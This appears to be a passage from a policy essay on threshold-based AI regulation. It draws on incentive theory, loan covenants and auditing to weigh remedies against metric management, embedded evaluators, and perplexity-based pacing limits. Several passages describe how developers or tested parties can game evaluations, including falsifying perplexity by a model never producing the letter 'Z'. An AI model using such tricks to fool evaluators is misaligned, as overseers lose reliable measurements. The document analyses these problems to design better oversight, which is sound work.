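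### Keeping part of the test secret

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that examiners should hide which part of a syllabus they would test, so that candidates would study all of it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, examine when this works. In their model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, but only the worker knows which one he finds easier. No published pay formula of the simple kind they study, or menu of such formulas, gets both workers who find the first task easier and workers who find the second easier to do some of each.

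The employer can do better by committing to choose between two formulas at random. Suppose one formula gives 80 percent of the weight to task A and 20 percent to task B, and the other does the reverse. Ten units of effort on A alone earn either 8 or 2, while five units on each task earn 5 under either formula. The average is the same, so a worker who dislikes risk will divide the effort, unless one task is much easier.

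Secrecy exposes workers to risk, and they want to be paid for bearing it. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent scheme is better if the worker has no private knowledge or barely minds risk, or if the employer has little need for balance. A secret scheme is better, for example, when the worker strongly dislikes risk and the employer can measure performance accurately.

It is unclear whether AI developers meet these conditions. A large company may not mind a poor score but fear a delayed release, and measurements of dangerous capabilities are noisy. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) also finds that randomizing has no value in its model of testing. In that model, whether to give several tests at once or in sequence depends on whether the party being tested would respond by faking its results or by improving.

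Regulators can publish the rule but keep the test questions secret, as examiners do. A developer would know the threshold and which abilities count, but not the questions or the test date. This makes it harder to tune a model to the test, without leaving an official to decide afterward what the threshold was.

*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an examiner who can hire, fire or keep testing a candidate who may fake good results. The need to deter faking limits how intensively the examiner can test. An examiner who can commit in advance keeps the test the same throughout, even when nearly certain about the candidate. This result supports fixing a schedule of evaluations beforehand, so that neither the developer nor a regulator impatient for a decision can cut it short.

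### What the practical remedies cost

| Remedy | Effect on metric management | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Graded consequences | Less to lose at any one line | Complexity |
| Several metrics, any one of which triggers | More numbers to shift | False alarms |
| Unannounced tests | Temporary shifts stop working | Disruption |
| Definitions frozen at signing | Removes one cheap method | Mistakes stay in force |
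| Outside consent to amendments | Makes that method harder to use | Delay |
| Anti-avoidance rules | Artificial steps gain nothing | Disputes over purpose |
| Power to designate below the line | Staying short gains less | Arbitrary discretion |

Graded consequences reduce the size of the shifts, but not the number of parties making them. Suppose the lender replaces one loss of $2 million with four losses of $0.5 million, at thresholds $2 million apart. The largest gap worth closing at each threshold falls from $2 million to $1 million. The number of borrowers who manage their net worth rises from 80 to 160, but they move it by an average of $0.5 million instead of $1 million, and their total spending falls from $53 million to $27 million. The lender gets less distorted figures but needs a longer contract. Testing and reporting duties for AI developers would be easy to grade. A veto over release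 is harder to divide, although a regulator could start with a short delay and extend it for models further past the threshold.

Adding metrics makes a rule harder to avoid only if crossing any one of them triggers it. California's full duties apply only to developers above both its compute and revenue thresholds, so a developer can avoid them by staying under either one. If crossing either threshold were enough, the developer would have to stay under both, but the law would also cover rich companies with small models. Letting any one metric trigger a rule also produces more false alarms. Three independent tests that each wrongly flag 5 percent of safe models will together wrongly flag about 14 percent of them.

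Unannounced tests work best against a party that meets a requirement only on the day of the test. A borrower that falls short of its required net worth for 60 days of each 90-day quarter, but tops it up on the last day, will pass every scheduled test. A test on a random day would catch it two times in three. For an AI model, the evaluator would also choose which saved version to test. Unannounced tests require standing access to the company's systems and interrupt people's work.

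Freezing a definition prevents a repeat of JPMorgan's switch to a new risk model after the bank broke its limit. But frontier AI changes quickly, and Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to provide for replacing a metric as well as updating its level. Accounting theory doesn't always favor rigid rules either. Dye (1995), in *Discretion vs Uniformity*, finds that giving managers more choice of accounting method is beneficial if their pay contracts are public or if expenses are the only part of earnings that can contain measurement error, but can be harmful otherwise. A developer that changes a definition could reduce the problem by publishing results under both the old and the new one for a year.

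Requiring consent to amendments protects little if the consenting party won't bear the loss, as when a lead bank plans to sell the loan. A milder rule would let AI companies loosen a threshold only for models they haven't started training. Under this rule, Anthropic's May 2025 change to its security standard would have come too late to apply to Claude Opus 4. However, a real drafting mistake would stay in force for at least one release.

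An anti-avoidance rule lets officials ignore a step whose main purpose was to stay short of the threshold. It is most clearly useful where an exemption depends on purpose, as with the AI Act's exemption for systems and models built solely for scientific research. Yew and colleagues describe how Japan used a research exemption from whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. Defendants in American patent cases have unsuccessfully claimed a similar exemption for work that made them money. The rule's drawback is that a developer can't be sure in advance how officials will see an ordinary business decision, such as ending a training run early. Ederer and colleagues cite legal scholars who think this vagueness is useful in tax law and in contracts, because it's hard for parties to plan around a threshold when they don't know exactly where it is.

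The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, but it must first consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, test results, autonomy and the number of users. A panel of independent scientists can prompt the Commission to act. In the loan example, if officials designated three-quarters of the borrowers that only just complied, the expected gain from complying would fall from $2 million to $0.5 million, and the range of gaps worth closing would halve.

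The power is credible only if the Commission has information about models below the threshold, though, and their developers have no duty to notify it. Developers could also stay just below another threshold in Annex XIII, which presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Developers can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months, which is a long time for a frontier model.

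### Who does the measuring

Most of these remedies depend on someone other than the developer seeing the data. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that they have since started work, and that a White House accord on superintelligence calls for similar steps across the industry. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October, six METR staff have this access, and the company compares their role to that of examiners stationed inside a bank. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

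| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Law | The company's commitment | Agreements with the company |
| Scope | The whole bank | Similar to an employee's | Agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Findings mostly stay confidential | Company has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Independent, but company can redact confidential material and request delays |
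| Power to order changes | Yes | No | No |

METR can tell the public things a bank examiner would have to keep secret, but it can't make Anthropic act on them. OpenAI's terms bring in more organizations, each with a narrower view. A scope agreed in advance may leave out the part of the company where the problem is. A delay matters if it lasts until after a release.

Outside measurement raises the chance of discovery, and how much this deters firms depends on the penalty. For the borrower in the first cost calculation, which risked an extra $3 million penalty, managing the metric stopped being worthwhile once the chance of discovery passed 34 percent. Without the extra penalty, the chance would have to pass 85 percent. Evaluators who can't impose penalties therefore have to be very good at detecting managed metrics, unless publishing their findings would hurt the company enough to deter it.

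Auditors seem to report more truthfully when the firms they audit don't choose or pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally picked and paid their own pollution auditors, who reported a suspicious number of readings just under the legal limit. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and the plants cut their pollution.

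Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a legislative framework from June 2026, would require frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. If developers choose their own evaluators, the system would resemble the one in Gujarat before the experiment. Random assignment would be harder to arrange in AI because few organizations can do the work, as METR's presence on both companies' lists suggests. Evaluators also have reputations to protect, and METR published its disagreement with Anthropic's August report. But when a company renews evaluators' access, it can still favor those it finds easiest to work with.

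Bank examiners have legal powers and don't depend on the bank for their access, but they can still be inconsistent or fail to act. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared state and federal examiners who took turns at the same American banks. The federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often, so a bank's rating depended partly on whose turn it was. In JPMorgan's case, the Senate investigation found that the bank had kept information from its main regulator. It also found that the regulator, which had examiners inside the bank, had failed to look into repeated breaches of risk limits that appeared in the bank's reports.

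### Proposals from late 2026

California lets developers set the definitions and has the government do the checking. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), defends this approach on the grounds that companies hold most of the expertise and that premature rules could entrench bad policy. It treats some basic questions as unsettled, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their safety frameworks should be. It also recommends that the state build its capacity for evaluation. The report's contributors illustrate how small the pool of experts is. Since working on it, one writer has moved to Anthropic, another has moved to California's emergency agency, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

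Amodei's November essay proposes federal legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself without people), and pacing the frontier. Requiring embedded evaluators would turn a company's voluntary commitment into a legal duty, which would fix the weakest point in METR's position. A speed limit would be harder to write because it needs an agreed measure of pace. METR's figure of 1.97 for one indicator at Anthropic, and the wide range around its other estimates, show how much room such a measure would leave for developers to manage around the limit.

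Anthropic has also adopted a fixed waiting period, which gives a developer no score to keep down. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. A developer could still argue about what counts as a new model, and the wait is the same length for harmless and dangerous models.

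In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning that race. Legislation would answer part of this objection. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects legislation to have a better chance once Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, though the White House may resist.

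OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, proposed shared safety standards. Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes the post's call for "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people. The post would also require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Downes reads this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, which seems too harsh, because the proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, so an inconclusive test would hold a model back. But if the developer decides what is sufficient and when a limit may evolve, the thresholds are no firmer than those in the companies' present frameworks.

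OpenAI has been more specific about the metric. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for comparing developers by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Pachocki proposes shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behavior. Better models have lower perplexity, so developers would have to stay above the perplexity limit. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

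The definition would need to account for differences in how models split text into tokens. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total log-perplexity of 1,050, a model that splits it into 1,500 tokens scores 0.70 per token, and one that splits it into 2,000 scores 0.525. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference.

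A limit on perplexity would also leave other routes to capability open. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity after initial training, capability rose by 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable reasoning models overall. Ivanov does not assume the same holds for the leading companies, but if it does, a cap would slow progress by at most about half. Developers might respond by putting more effort into later training and longer reasoning, which would make the slowdown even smaller.

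Perplexity is also easy to falsify. Ivanov notes that a model would have infinite perplexity if it never produced the letter Z, however capable it was. An evaluator would notice such a crude trick, but subtler ones might work. This is close to the case in which Perez-Richet and Skreta find that only detection helps, so an evaluator would probably have to monitor the training run instead of accepting a final perplexity score.

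It is not settled who would do that. Under OpenAI's earlier policy blueprint, a strengthened Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would have evaluated frontier models and measured self-improvement. According to a critique published by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the blueprint presents as a list obligations that actually form a sequence, with prerequisites it doesn't state. A perplexity limit would also require a common set of test texts that no developer has trained on, a rule for counting tokens, and evaluators with a right to be present while the model trains.
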